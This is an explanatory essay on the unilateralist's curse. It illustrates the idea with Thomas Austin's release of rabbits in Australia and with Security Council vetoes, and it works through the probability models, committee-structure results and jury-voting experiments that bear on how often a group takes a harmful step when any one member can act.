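# The unilateralist's curse: how the most permissive actor sets collective risk, and how norms respond to accidents

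## What is the unilateralist's curse?

The unilateralist's curse is a problem in group decision-making that can arise when several people, firms or governments each have the power to take a step that affects everyone, and each decides alone. The step goes ahead if even one of them favours it, so the outcome depends on whoever is most willing to act. As a result, even well-meaning groups take harmful steps more often than they would if they followed their average judgement.

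One example is the spread of rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier in Victoria, wanted rabbits to hunt on his estate and asked his family in England to send some. Thirteen left England, probably bred on the voyage, and had become twenty-four by the time they reached Melbourne on Christmas Day 1859. Within three years there were thousands. Their descendants spread at about 100 kilometres a year, faster than any other introduced mammal on record, and in fifty years they covered an area thirteen times their native range in Iberia. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, put the present cost to Australian agriculture at $200 million a year.

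The term comes from three Oxford researchers. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) set out the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and used Austin to illustrate it. The finished version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), appeared in the journal *Social Epistemology*. It points out that many people in the 1850s could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and that it took only one of them to do so. It also repeats a remark attributed to Austin, that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm", though the earliest source given in the working paper's notes is a magazine article from 2007.

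The history fits the illustration only in part. Peacock and Abbott (2013), in *The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions*, collected more than 90 records of rabbits in Australia from before Austin's release, and describe releases as frequent and widespread. Many other settlers had therefore released rabbits without the same result, rather than weighing the danger and holding back. Peacock and Abbott credit the quoll, a small marsupial predator, with killing off the early arrivals. Alves and colleagues point instead to ancestry. The earlier rabbits were mostly domestic, some of them tame and floppy-eared, while Austin's shipment included wild stock, and 57 of the 62 mainland rabbits whose DNA they sequenced fell into a single group that they trace to his estate. The example still has the right structure, because Austin needed nobody's consent and his decision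 determined the outcome for the whole continent.

### Why good intentions and fair judgement are not enough

Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake or block an initiative regardless of whether the others cooperate or object. The unilateralist's curse is that, if each member follows their own judgement about the common good in such a situation, the initiative will go ahead more often than is good for the group. They also assume that the initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. For example, releasing rabbits does the same damage whichever landowner does it.

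The unilateralist's curse can arise even when everyone is unselfish and nobody's judgement is biased towards action. Suppose five people are each deciding whether to release a new organism, and the release would in fact be worth −2 on a scale they all accept. Their estimates are off by +3, +1, 0, −1 and −3. The errors cancel, so the average estimate is exactly right. But the first person estimates the value at +1 and, acting in good faith, releases the organism. The other four correctly thought the release was a bad idea but could not stop it.

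Suppose instead that the release is worth +2 and the five errors are the same. Four people favour it, so it happens, and the one pessimist's mistake has no effect. Optimistic and pessimistic errors are equally common in this group, but because one person is enough to act, only an optimistic error can do damage on its own. Each additional person makes it more likely that someone will overestimate the value of a harmful release by enough to go ahead with it.

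A general tendency to optimism would raise the risk further. In a note to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues set that aside as a separate problem, because it would also mislead someone deciding alone.

The step need not be irreversible either, although the problem is worse when it is. A group can undo some mistakes if it notices them in time, but undoing them takes work, and members who still disagree may keep reversing one another's actions. Australians tried hard to undo Austin's release of rabbits. The National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced* gives an estimate of 320,000 kilometres of rabbit-proof fence at the height of the building boom, and describes two introduced viruses that killed many rabbits until the survivors developed resistance. Despite these efforts, Australia still has at least 150 million feral rabbits.

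### Optimism, values and private gain

The most permissive actor is the one most willing to take the risky step. An actor may be more willing than the others for more than one reason. The definition of the curse refers to an actor who shares everyone else's aims but is too optimistic about the consequences.

Different values can produce the same result even when everyone agrees on the consequences, because people may care about different consequences and so disagree about whether the total is good. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case that partly fits this. In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had chosen to keep the mechanism secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and printed it. They accepted that publication might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa develop a bomb,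 but thought that opening up a secretive nuclear policy justified the risk. It is hard to tell how much of their disagreement with the governments was about the consequences and how much was about the value of public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to call the decision a mistake.

The third motive is private gain, where the actor enjoys the benefit and other people bear most of the harm. This at least partly describes Austin, who imported rabbits for sport with a fellow landowner, Thomas Holt, according to the Australian National University page *Life sentences Australia’s rabbits*. If the remark attributed to him is genuine, it shows all three motives: he expected "little harm", valued "a touch of home", and looked forward to "a spot of hunting".

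Only over-optimism gives the unilateralist's curse as defined. People often use the name loosely for cases of differing values or self-interest too, because all three let one actor set the outcome for everybody. The difference matters for remedies. Suppose nineteen of twenty equally well-informed governments have considered a proposal and rejected it. If the twentieth favours it out of optimism, the nineteen refusals are evidence that its estimate is wrong, and a sensible government would reconsider. If it favours the proposal because its values differ, the refusals give it little reason to reconsider. If it stands to profit, it may have known all along that the others would object. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which actors become less ready to act alone. The principle applies expressly to people who are acting out of concern for the common good.

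It is not always clear whether someone has misjudged a step's value or holds different values. The definition assumes that a step has a true value which estimates can miss, but people who disagree about what is good may also disagree about whether such a true value exists. The working paper leaves open exactly how people's wellbeing adds up to a common good.

### Three neighbouring problems

Bostrom and colleagues built the idea on the winner's curse, a problem with auctions. Bidders each estimate what an item is worth, and the highest bidder gets it. If the average estimate is about right, the winner tends to overpay, and this becomes more likely as the number of bidders grows. Armstrong, another Oxford researcher, argues in his reply, *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (2016), that an actor in a unilateralist situation should mark down the estimated benefit, just as bidders can protect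 themselves by bidding below their estimates. The two problems differ in who bears the loss. A bidder who overpays loses their own money, which is a good reason to be careful next time, but most of the damage from Austin's rabbits fell on other farmers.

In the tragedy of the commons, herders overgraze a shared pasture because each gets the whole benefit of adding an animal but bears only a fraction of the damage. This can happen without any misjudgment, since every herder may foresee the result. The damage is also the sum of many small contributions, so each herder's choice makes only a small difference. In a unilateralist situation, a single contribution does all the damage, and restraint by everyone else achieves nothing. Armstrong classes pollution as a commons problem, calling it more a matter of coordination.

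The unilateralist's curse also differs from a competitive race. Racers hurry or skip precautions because a rival may get there first, even though every one of them might prefer that they all stopped. If the rivals disappeared, a racer would slow down, but an actor who believes the step is good would still take it.

A decision can involve both a race and the unilateralist's curse. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might start an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought it likely that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat acted out of fear of a rival, as in a race. But he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, so his decision also fits the unilateralist's curse,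 in which one person who can act alone does so because of a mistaken estimate.

### When any one actor can block

The problem also arises in spoiler cases, where any one actor can prevent a step. The actor with the most pessimistic estimate then decides for the group, which passes up good steps too often. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as formally the same problem with the sign reversed. They illustrate it with the Norse myth of Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld agreed to release if every object, living and dead, would weep for him. Everything wept except one giantess, so Baldr stayed in the underworld.

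Their modern illustration is the United Nations Security Council. It has fifteen members, and any of the five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can defeat a resolution by voting against it. Two of them sometimes veto together, although one veto is enough, as China and Russia did over a US-backed panel of experts on Iran sanctions (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

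On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco annexed in 1975. The draft would have backed Moroccan sovereignty and closed the UN peacekeeping mission whose job had been to help prepare a referendum there. Eleven members had voted for it, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026), so Russia's opposition alone defeated it. A rival Russian draft, which would have extended the mission for a year, then failed for lack of support. It won three of the nine votes it needed, as Lederer (2026) reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. With neither draft adopted, the mission's mandate was due to run out the next day.

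Russia has long wanted a referendum with independence as an option, so it disagreed with the majority about the goal and perhaps also about the likely effects. That makes this veto hard to call an error of pessimism. The same reasons that can make one actor the most permissive can also make one the most obstructive. Bostrom and colleagues allow for this, writing that some vetoes presumably reflect national interests, while others may reflect a different estimate of the common good. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would impede peace talks. Giving members vetoes is therefore no simple cure for the unilateralist's curse, because a group that does so may go from taking too many bad steps to taking too few good ones.

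### Norms, rules and accidents

Many unilateralist situations end harmlessly because safeguards prevent the damage an optimist might otherwise cause. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher who uses computer screening to find a promising malaria drug, but also sees a warning of side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to catch such dangers. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where such safeguards are missing, as with very rare disasters, under-regulated fields and new technologies.

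Some of that protection is informal. A *descriptive norm* is what people in a group believe most members do. An *injunctive norm* is what they believe members ought to do. A *formal rule* is a law, regulation, licence or funding condition. The three can easily differ. On a road with a limit of 100 kilometres an hour, drivers may believe that most people drive at 110 and that nobody ought to drive at 130, and they may all be breaking the law without feeling that they are doing anything unusual.

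In a unilateralist situation, the boldest member of the group sets the risk, but norms may depend on what most members do. One claim to test is that people judge what is normal and acceptable by typical practice. If so, a lone maverick will not change everyone else's standards, which is reassuring. However, a group could still run the risk that its least cautious member chooses, even if nearly every member respects cautious norms. A norm that restrains the typical herder does a great deal to protect a shared pasture, but such a norm may do very little where one exception is enough to cause harm. The claim could also be false, since bold actors attract attention and other people may come to treat them as the standard.

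The other claim is that visible accidents make norms and rules stricter. Public policy scholars use the term *focusing event* for a sudden, harmful and visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. Armstrong assumes a similar process when he writes that institutions "clearly adapt to past problems". He also warns that memories fade and that societies prepare badly for rare disasters, so institutions may learn least about the risks with the highest stakes.

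Austin's rabbits are an awkward case for this second claim, because the early signs of harm were visible but people could mistake them for success. In 1865 Austin told the *Geelong Advertiser* that he had killed 20,000 rabbits on his estate, and Alves and colleagues recount that he meant this as a tribute to the animal's fertility. Queensland had passed an act to protect imported game in 1863, and Western Australia passed one for the destruction of rabbits in 1883. Peacock and Abbott list both statutes among their sources. The shift from protection to destruction fits the claim, but two laws from two colonies cannot show that the damage caused it. The rabbits also did not become a disaster on any one day, and people have much less to react to when harm arrives gradually and is welcome at first than when there is an explosion or a crash.

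## How much does each extra decision-maker raise the risk?

The example of five people and a new organism specified each person's error in advance, which made the outcome certain. In practice nobody knows the errors beforehand, so we need the probability that at least one will be large enough to cause a harmful release. Bostrom and colleagues calculate it with a short model.

### From one wrong "yes" to the group's risk

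The step has a true value, V*, which is negative if the step is harmful. Nobody knows V*, but each actor has an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if that estimate is above zero. The errors are independent of one another, and F(x) is the probability that any given error is at most x.

When a step is harmful, an estimate of it comes out above zero only if the error is greater than −V*, the size of the harm. The chance p that a given actor wrongly says yes is therefore

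p = 1 − F(−V*)

A harmful step stays undone only if every actor says no. Each of them does so with probability 1 − p, and because the errors are independent, the chance that all N of them do so is (1 − p)^N. The chance P that at least one goes ahead is the remainder:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. One actor alone wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With two actors, the chance that both hold back is 0.84 × 0.84, or 71%, which leaves a risk of 29%. Bostrom and colleagues state that the risk passes 50% with four actors, but it is 49.9% with four and passes 50% only with five. The table shows the risk for larger groups and for more harmful steps.

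| Number of actors | V* = −1 | V* = −2 | V* = −3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 2.7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90% | 13% |

An extra actor adds to the risk only when they say yes and everyone else has said no. In a group that already has N members, the chance of that is p(1 − p)^N. When V* is −1, the second actor adds 13 percentage points, the tenth adds 3 and the twentieth adds less than 1. The twentieth actor is as error-prone as the second, but one of the first nineteen has probably gone ahead.

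When a step is very harmful, with V* at −3, two actors hardly ever both make the mistake of taking it, so the risk is close to N times p, and the twentieth actor adds almost as much risk as the second. A large group that has stopped worrying about new members, because they make little difference to everyday mistakes, could therefore be underestimating how much they raise the risk of the worst ones.

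The harm matters only relative to the size of the errors. If the standard deviation doubles, a step worth −2 becomes as risky as a step worth −1 was before, and the risk for five actors rises from 11% to 58%. Armstrong thinks errors are large relative to the harm in gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous or more transmissible in order to study it. Data on rare disasters is scarce, so estimates of the danger depend heavily on the model used, and people reach very different views.

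The right-hand column of the table also depends on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. The Laplace distribution has fatter tails, so large errors are more common even with the same standard deviation of 1. With Laplace errors, the chance that at least one of a hundred actors takes a step worth −3 is 51% instead of 13%. The choice of curve matters much less for steps worth −1. The model is therefore least reliable for the worst harms, where the bell curve may well give figures that are too low.

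### The average and the extreme

As more actors join, the average of their estimates stays centred on V* and usually gets closer to it, but the highest estimate tends to move further above it. Smith and Winkler (2006) calculated how far in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which studies a single decision-maker who compares several options, picks the one with the highest estimate and tends to be disappointed. The same arithmetic applies here because both problems depend on the largest of several random errors. The expected highest error is 0.85 standard deviations for three estimates, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten (reproduced in Ben-Haim 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*).

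If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the expected highest error is 1.87 among twenty estimates and 2.51 among a hundred. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives 5.015 as the expected gap between the highest and lowest of a hundred normal values, and the expected highest error is half of that. Increasing the group from five to a hundred therefore only about doubles the expected highest error, but that can be enough to change the decision. If V* is −1, the most optimistic of five actors will on average put the value at +0.16, and the most optimistic of twenty will put it at +0.87.

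If the same five actors averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would take the harmful step 1.3% of the time, compared with 58% when each can act alone. With twenty actors, the rate would be about four in a million if they followed the average, and 97% if the most optimistic one could act alone.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of this result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem. Both results hold for the same people, though they seem to conflict. When V* is −1, each actor is right 84% of the time, and a majority of five is wrong only 3% of the time. But the vote prevents the harm only if anyone outvoted in favour of acting accepts the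 result.

### Mistakes that actors share

Real actors often read the same studies and consult the same experts, so their errors are rarely independent. Smith and Winkler give an example with two estimates, each equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one is too high. If the errors always match, the chance falls to 50%, the same as for one estimate.

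In the general case, suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. Each error is then the sum of a part that everyone shares and a private part with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ). The shared part moves all the estimates equally and averages zero, so only the private parts affect the expected highest error. It is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the errors were independent.

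If twenty governments' errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all rely on the same climate model, the expected highest error is 1.32, compared with 1.87 if the errors were independent. If V* is −1, the correlation lowers the chance that at least one government goes ahead from 97% to 65%, about the same as with six independent governments. An actor who copies somebody else's analysis therefore adds less risk than one who does a new analysis.

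However, shared mistakes also make the average less trustworthy, because they do not cancel out. The average estimate of these twenty governments is wrongly positive 8% of the time, compared with four times in a million if their errors were independent. If their errors were perfectly correlated, twenty governments would carry the same 16% risk as one, and consulting one another would not help.

### Unequal accuracy and unequal caution

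When actors differ in accuracy, each has their own p. The chance that they all hold back is the product of each actor's chance of holding back. Ben-Haim derives this rule for the highest of several estimates. Suppose four careful actors have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a fifth, careless actor has errors with a standard deviation of 2. Their average variance is the same as for five ordinary actors.

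For a step worth −1, this mixed group is safer than the ordinary one, with a risk of 37% instead of 58%, because its four careful members seldom make a mistake that large. For a step worth −3, its risk is higher, at 6.7% instead of 0.7%, and nearly all of it comes from the careless member. If a mistake would be catastrophic, the accuracy of the group's worst judge is a much better guide to its safety than the group's typical accuracy.

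Actors may also differ in how good a step must look before they take it. So far, everyone has acted on any estimate above zero. Suppose instead that four of the five wait for an estimate above +1. If the fifth does the same, the risk for a step worth −1 is 11%. But if the fifth stands to profit and will act on any estimate above −1, even when they think the step does harm, the risk is 54%. This is close to the 58% risk when all five act on any estimate above zero.

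There is some evidence that people's thresholds vary this much. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people usually act alone too often. *Unilateralist* (Baldava, 2025), a student simulation, approximates the behaviour in one of them, a game in which players get private hints about which of two boxes holds a reward. The simulated players act only if a hint is reliable enough. For a group of three playing for a cent, the required reliability averages about 76%, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points, and each extra member raises the average by only 0.025 points. On those figures, members of a group of a hundred would be barely more cautious than members of a group of three. Baldava's bell curve fits the data only roughly, so the spread matters more here than the exact figures.

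Variation in thresholds adds to variation in estimates, because the actor who moves first may be unusually optimistic, unusually easy to satisfy, or both. If thresholds vary around zero as widely as the errors in estimates do, the chance that at least one of five actors takes a step worth −1 rises from 58% to 75%.

All these figures assume that actors do not become more cautious when they learn how many others could act. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a rational actor would raise their threshold for acting, so risk would not necessarily rise steadily with group size.

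### Steps the group can undo

If a group can reverse a step, the chance that somebody takes it stays the same but the loss is smaller. Suppose a group of twenty notices the damage after a tenth of it has happened, and reversing the step adds a loss equal to another tenth. For a step worth −1, the average loss falls from 0.97 to about 0.19. This reduction depends on the group noticing in time. Australia, for example, did not notice the damage from introduced rabbits early enough to reverse it.

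The outcome also depends on who can reverse a step. If any member can, a group of five will almost always include someone who wants to undo a step worth −1. But if V* is +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one of the five thinks the step harmful and reverses it. For either value, a group of five has a 58% chance of containing both a supporter and an opponent, and a group of twenty has a 97% chance. When both are present, the outcome may depend on who acts last.

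Facing the same choice repeatedly also raises the risk of an irreversible step, because every actor has to hold back every time and a single lapse is permanent. Five actors who reconsider once a year for four years, with fresh and independent errors each time, have as many chances to make a mistake as twenty actors deciding once, so the risk for a step worth −1 is again 97%. The true figure would be lower, because people's opinions do not change that much from year to year.

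### One approval or unanimous approval

Economists had studied the same arithmetic long before anyone named the curse. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compared a *polyarchy*, in which any one decision-maker can approve a project, with a *hierarchy*, in which every level must approve it. Sah and Stiglitz had in mind market economies, where an inventor rejected by one firm can try another, and central planning, where a single bureau's rejection is final.

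If two decision-makers each independently approve a project with probability p, a hierarchy, which needs both approvals, accepts it with probability p². A polyarchy, which needs only one approval, accepts it with probability 2p − p². The difference is 2p(1 − p) whether the project is good or bad, so a polyarchy accepts more bad projects and rejects fewer good ones. A unilateralist situation is a polyarchy, though nobody designed it as one. A spoiler case, in which any one actor can block the project, corresponds to a hierarchy.

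*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the model to committees of any size that require any number of approvals. The table applies it to the five actors from before, who each misjudge a step worth −1 or +1 about 16% of the time.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance of taking a step worth −1 | Chance of missing a step worth +1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (polyarchy) | 58% | 0.01% |
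| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 (majority) | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.01% | 58% |

In a polyarchy, requiring a second approval removes more than two thirds of the risk of a harmful step, because most of that risk comes from cases where exactly one person says yes. It also leads to very few missed opportunities. Similarly, letting a project go ahead despite one objection prevents most of the missed opportunities that a unanimity rule causes.

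If members recognise good and bad projects equally well, Sah and Stiglitz's formula implies that a polyarchy does better than a hierarchy when the share of good projects times the typical gain exceeds the share of bad projects times the typical loss. Suppose nine projects in ten are good, but a bad one loses twenty times what a good one gains. The comparison is then 0.9 against 2, so requiring unanimity is better, even though most of the projects it blocks would have been beneficial. A society can therefore benefit from letting people act alone on ordinary inventions but be harmed by letting them do so on dangerous ones.

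*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) tested the theory on 609 mutual funds and more than 150,000 decisions about which stocks to buy. Funds that required more managers to agree bought fewer stocks, made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones, as the theory predicts. This is good support for the basic mechanism, because stock returns are close to random and any effect of structure is hard to detect. It is weaker evidence that structure caused the differences, since cautious firms may be more likely to require agreement.

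Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, use the same two structures to study willingness to take risks. They convert each member's utility function, which gives the value the member places on each possible outcome, into a probability of approval. They then combine these probabilities under polyarchy or unanimity and work backwards to the utility function of a single person who would behave as the group does. For each outcome, this person's utility is roughly that of the keenest member under polyarchy and that of the least keen member under unanimity. The difference between the two widens as the group grows.

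In Csaszar and Eklund's main example, two members face a bet that wins or loses 10. The first member is easily pleased, and the second reacts more strongly to both gains and losses. Csaszar and Eklund find that the pair would need at least a 73% chance of winning to take the bet under unanimity, but only 11% under polyarchy. With the same utility functions, the first member alone would need 25% and the second 58%, so unanimity appears to make the pair more cautious than either member alone, and polyarchy less cautious than either.

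That last result depends on treating the pair as one person who values a win and a loss separately and then weighs them by their chances. If each member instead judged the bet as a whole, the two structures would still differ widely. The pair would accept the bet once the chance of winning reached about 25% under polyarchy and about 58% under unanimity. The polyarchy figure is lower because approval from the first member, who is easier to satisfy, would be enough.

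## Do careful reasoners escape the curse?

The figures so far describe naive actors, who apply the same standard no matter how many others could act. A careful actor would notice that a large group probably contains somebody too optimistic and allow for the chance of being that person. In theory, this reasoning considerably lowers the risk but does not eliminate it. In experiments, most people do not reason this way unless they can see what the others have chosen.

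### Bidding below the estimate

Suppose ten firms want the same oil field, and one of them estimates it is worth $100 million. Because of the winner's curse, that figure is probably too high if the firm wins. A sensible firm works out what the field would be worth if its estimate were the highest of the ten, and bids no more than that. Economists call this *bid shading*. The firm can do it before the auction, without knowing anyone else's estimate.

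An actor in a unilateralist situation can make a similar correction. The actor's choice matters only in the *decisive case*, in which nobody else takes the step, because otherwise the step happens anyway. When judging the step, the actor should therefore assume that everyone else has declined or, in a spoiler case, that everyone else is in favour.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make people. In their example, the value of the step comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so good and harmful steps are equally common. Errors in people's estimates follow the same distribution. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two actors, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

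At these thresholds, the step's expected value in the decisive case is zero. A lone actor whose estimate is 1 should expect a true value of only 0.5, because on average half of a high estimate is error. If three other people also assessed the step and all estimated its value at below 1, the expected value falls to about zero.

With four naive actors, the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 is about 50%. If all four use the threshold of 1, the chance falls to 9%. They then miss a step worth +1 about 6% of the time, while naive actors would almost never miss it. They still do better than a lone actor, who would get each of these steps wrong 16% of the time.

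The calculation requires everyone to know how many actors there are, how common good steps are and how large the errors tend to be. If each of the four thinks only one other person can act and so uses the threshold for two, the risk for a step worth −1 rises from 9% to 23%. They must also know that the errors are independent. If the other three all relied on the same study, their refusals are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and the right threshold is lower.

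Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually reason this way, because people have limited powers of calculation and the value of a real decision rarely comes as a single number. They also consider the game theorist Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that two rational people who start with the same beliefs cannot disagree once their current opinions are common knowledge. Opinions are common knowledge when each person knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Actors who met these conditions would agree about the step, and the curse would disappear. But people start with different beliefs, and making everyone's honest opinion common knowledge is about as hard as sharing all the data, whereas reasoning about the decisive case needs no communication.

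### Why simple rules defeat themselves

It is hard to work out what to do in the decisive case, because what an actor can infer from the others' inaction depends on how they decided. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed this problem for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), and their method applies directly here.

Suppose n researchers have all found the same result, and any of them could publish it. Publication is equally likely to be good or harmful. Each researcher has a private signal, a yes or no that is right with probability p. Assume for now that publishing wrongly and staying silent wrongly are equally bad, so each researcher wants to publish if the chance that publication is good exceeds 50%.

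The first rule to test is "act on your own signal". It is an equilibrium if nobody could do better by departing from it while the others keep to it. Take a researcher with a favourable signal. In the decisive case the other n − 1 researchers have stayed silent, so under this rule all of them must have had unfavourable signals. The one favourable signal cancels one of these, which leaves n − 2 pieces of evidence against publication. The odds that publication is good are therefore

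((1 − p)/p)^(n − 2) to 1

If signals are right 75% of the time, the chance is 25% with three researchers and less than one in a million with fifteen. The researcher should stay silent despite the favourable signal, so the rule is not an equilibrium for any group of three or more.

Never publishing is not an equilibrium for careful researchers either. If the others stay silent whatever they see, their silence carries no information. A researcher with a favourable signal then has only that signal as evidence. It gives a 75% chance that publication is good, so the researcher should publish.

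The solution lies in between. A researcher with an unfavourable signal stays silent, and one with a favourable signal publishes with some probability, p_g. Game theorists call this a *mixed strategy*. The probability can describe either a researcher choosing at random or variation between researchers, some of whom publish on a favourable signal while others do not.

The right value of p_g leaves a researcher with a favourable signal exactly indifferent in the decisive case. Let q be the chance of a good outcome that an actor requires before acting. It is 50% when the two mistakes are equally bad, and 90% when a harmful publication is nine times as bad as a missed opportunity. Any other researcher stays silent with probability 1 − p·p_g if publication is good and 1 − (1 − p)p_g if it is harmful. The odds that it is good, given a favourable signal and n − 1 silent colleagues, are

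[p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − p·p_g)/(1 − (1 − p)p_g)]^(n − 1)

Setting these odds equal to q/(1 − q) and solving for p_g gives

p_g = (1 − x)/(p − x(1 − p)), where x = [q(1 − p)/((1 − q)p)]^(1/(n − 1))

The formula holds when q is below p. If q is above p, a favourable signal on its own would not persuade anyone to act, and "never act" becomes an equilibrium after all. If the formula gives a number above 1, everyone should always act on a favourable signal. This happens, for example, with three researchers whose signals are right 60% of the time and who need only a 10% chance of a good outcome. In the decisive case the chance is still 40%, so the curse gives them no reason to hold back.

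### Fifteen careful actors

With fifteen researchers, signals that are right 75% of the time, and q at 50%, x is 0.925 and p_g is 0.145. Each researcher with a favourable signal therefore publishes about 15% of the time. The table compares how often the group goes wrong when its members are careful, when they are naive, and when they decide by majority vote.

| Number of actors | Naive: harmful step taken | Careful: harmful step taken | Careful: good step missed | Majority vote: either mistake |
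| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 58% | 44% | 11% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 43% | 14% | 10% |
| 15 | 99% | 43% | 18% | 2% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 42% | 19% | under 0.01% |

When actors reason carefully, the risk of a harmful step stays between 42% and 44% however many of them there are. But in a larger group each actor holds back more, so the group misses more good steps.

Even so, a 43% risk is high. One researcher deciding alone would take a harmful step 25% of the time and miss a good one 25% of the time. Fifteen careful researchers make a mistake about 30% of the time on average, and no other rule that they could each follow separately would lower that rate. They would do better to let any one of them decide. Their fifteen signals provide plenty of evidence, which a vote could easily combine, but they have no way to combine it when each acts separately.

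This result is less encouraging than the one for thresholds, where four careful actors did better than one, because the actors have a different kind of evidence. When estimates come in degrees, a threshold stops actors who are mildly in favour but lets those with strong evidence go ahead. Actors can't tell from a yes-or-no signal how strong the evidence is, so they can be more cautious only by acting less often on all favourable signals alike. Most real judgements come in degrees, though people may not be good at telling how strong their own evidence is.

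The stakes matter more than the number of actors. If the fifteen researchers require a 70% chance of a good outcome instead of 50%, the risk of a harmful publication drops from 43% to 12%, but they fail to publish a good result 67% of the time. That may be acceptable for a result that could help someone build a weapon, but it would be a poor trade-off for an ordinary medical finding.

### What jurors and voters do

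Jury votes can test whether people consider the case in which their own vote decides the outcome. When a conviction must be unanimous, a single vote to acquit prevents it, so a juror who leans towards acquittal should reason that this vote matters only if everyone else votes to convict. In that case the others have probably seen signs of guilt, so some jurors should vote to convict against their own reading of the evidence. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* notes the odd consequence that a jury is more likely to convict an innocent person under unanimity than under majority rule.

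*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested this in the laboratory. Groups of three or six people needed either a majority or a unanimous vote for the equivalent of a conviction, and some groups discussed the case first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts.

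This looks like evidence of careful reasoning, but people might vote that way for other reasons. In their working paper *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (2012), Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa point out that under unanimity one vote to acquit settles the matter, so some jurors may vote to convict just to avoid making the final decision. Such reluctance could also restrain an over-optimistic actor, but it would not make people more cautious when the others' silence is stronger evidence.

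Esponda and Vespa designed an experiment to separate the reasoning from other motives and from arithmetic errors. The computer drew a ball from a jar of ten red and blue balls. The participant knew how many of each colour the jar held but did not see the ball drawn. Two computerised voters saw the ball and both voted red if it was red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a probability that the participant also knew. The participant then cast the third vote and won $2 if the majority named the right colour.

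Voting blue is always the best choice, even if nine of the ten balls are red. The participant's vote matters only if the two computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue. The participant doesn't need to calculate anything and knows how the computers vote.

Even so, most people failed. About 10% voted correctly from the first round. By the fortieth round, 19% of those who received no feedback and 47% of those who learned the result of every round were voting correctly. Most of the others voted for the colour more common in the jar or the colour the computers were more likely to choose. Questions designed to draw attention to the decisive case had almost no effect. A written explanation of the right answer raised the success rates to 57% and 62%, but many people went wrong again when the colours switched roles. The published version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information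 Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014), reports an overall failure rate of between 50% and 80%, depending on feedback.

In a second version, a new set of participants saw the computers' votes before casting their own. When the computers disagreed, 78% now made the right choice, so most could work out what the disagreement meant once they saw it. Esponda and Vespa then asked them to advise someone who would vote without seeing the computers' votes, and only 21% gave the right advice. The jury model predicts the same choices whatever the order of voting, but the order had a very large effect on these participants.

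Ward's results in *Essays in Experimental Economics* are less discouraging. In several variations of the jury game, many participants behaved as if they had thought about the decisive case, but they largely failed to do so in another, perhaps because the other voters' strategies were counterintuitive. The jury games and the jar game are also not quite unilateralist situations, because their participants were voting. The closest evidence comes from experiments by Lewis, Allen and colleagues, in which any one player could act for the group. Players there also usually acted alone too often.

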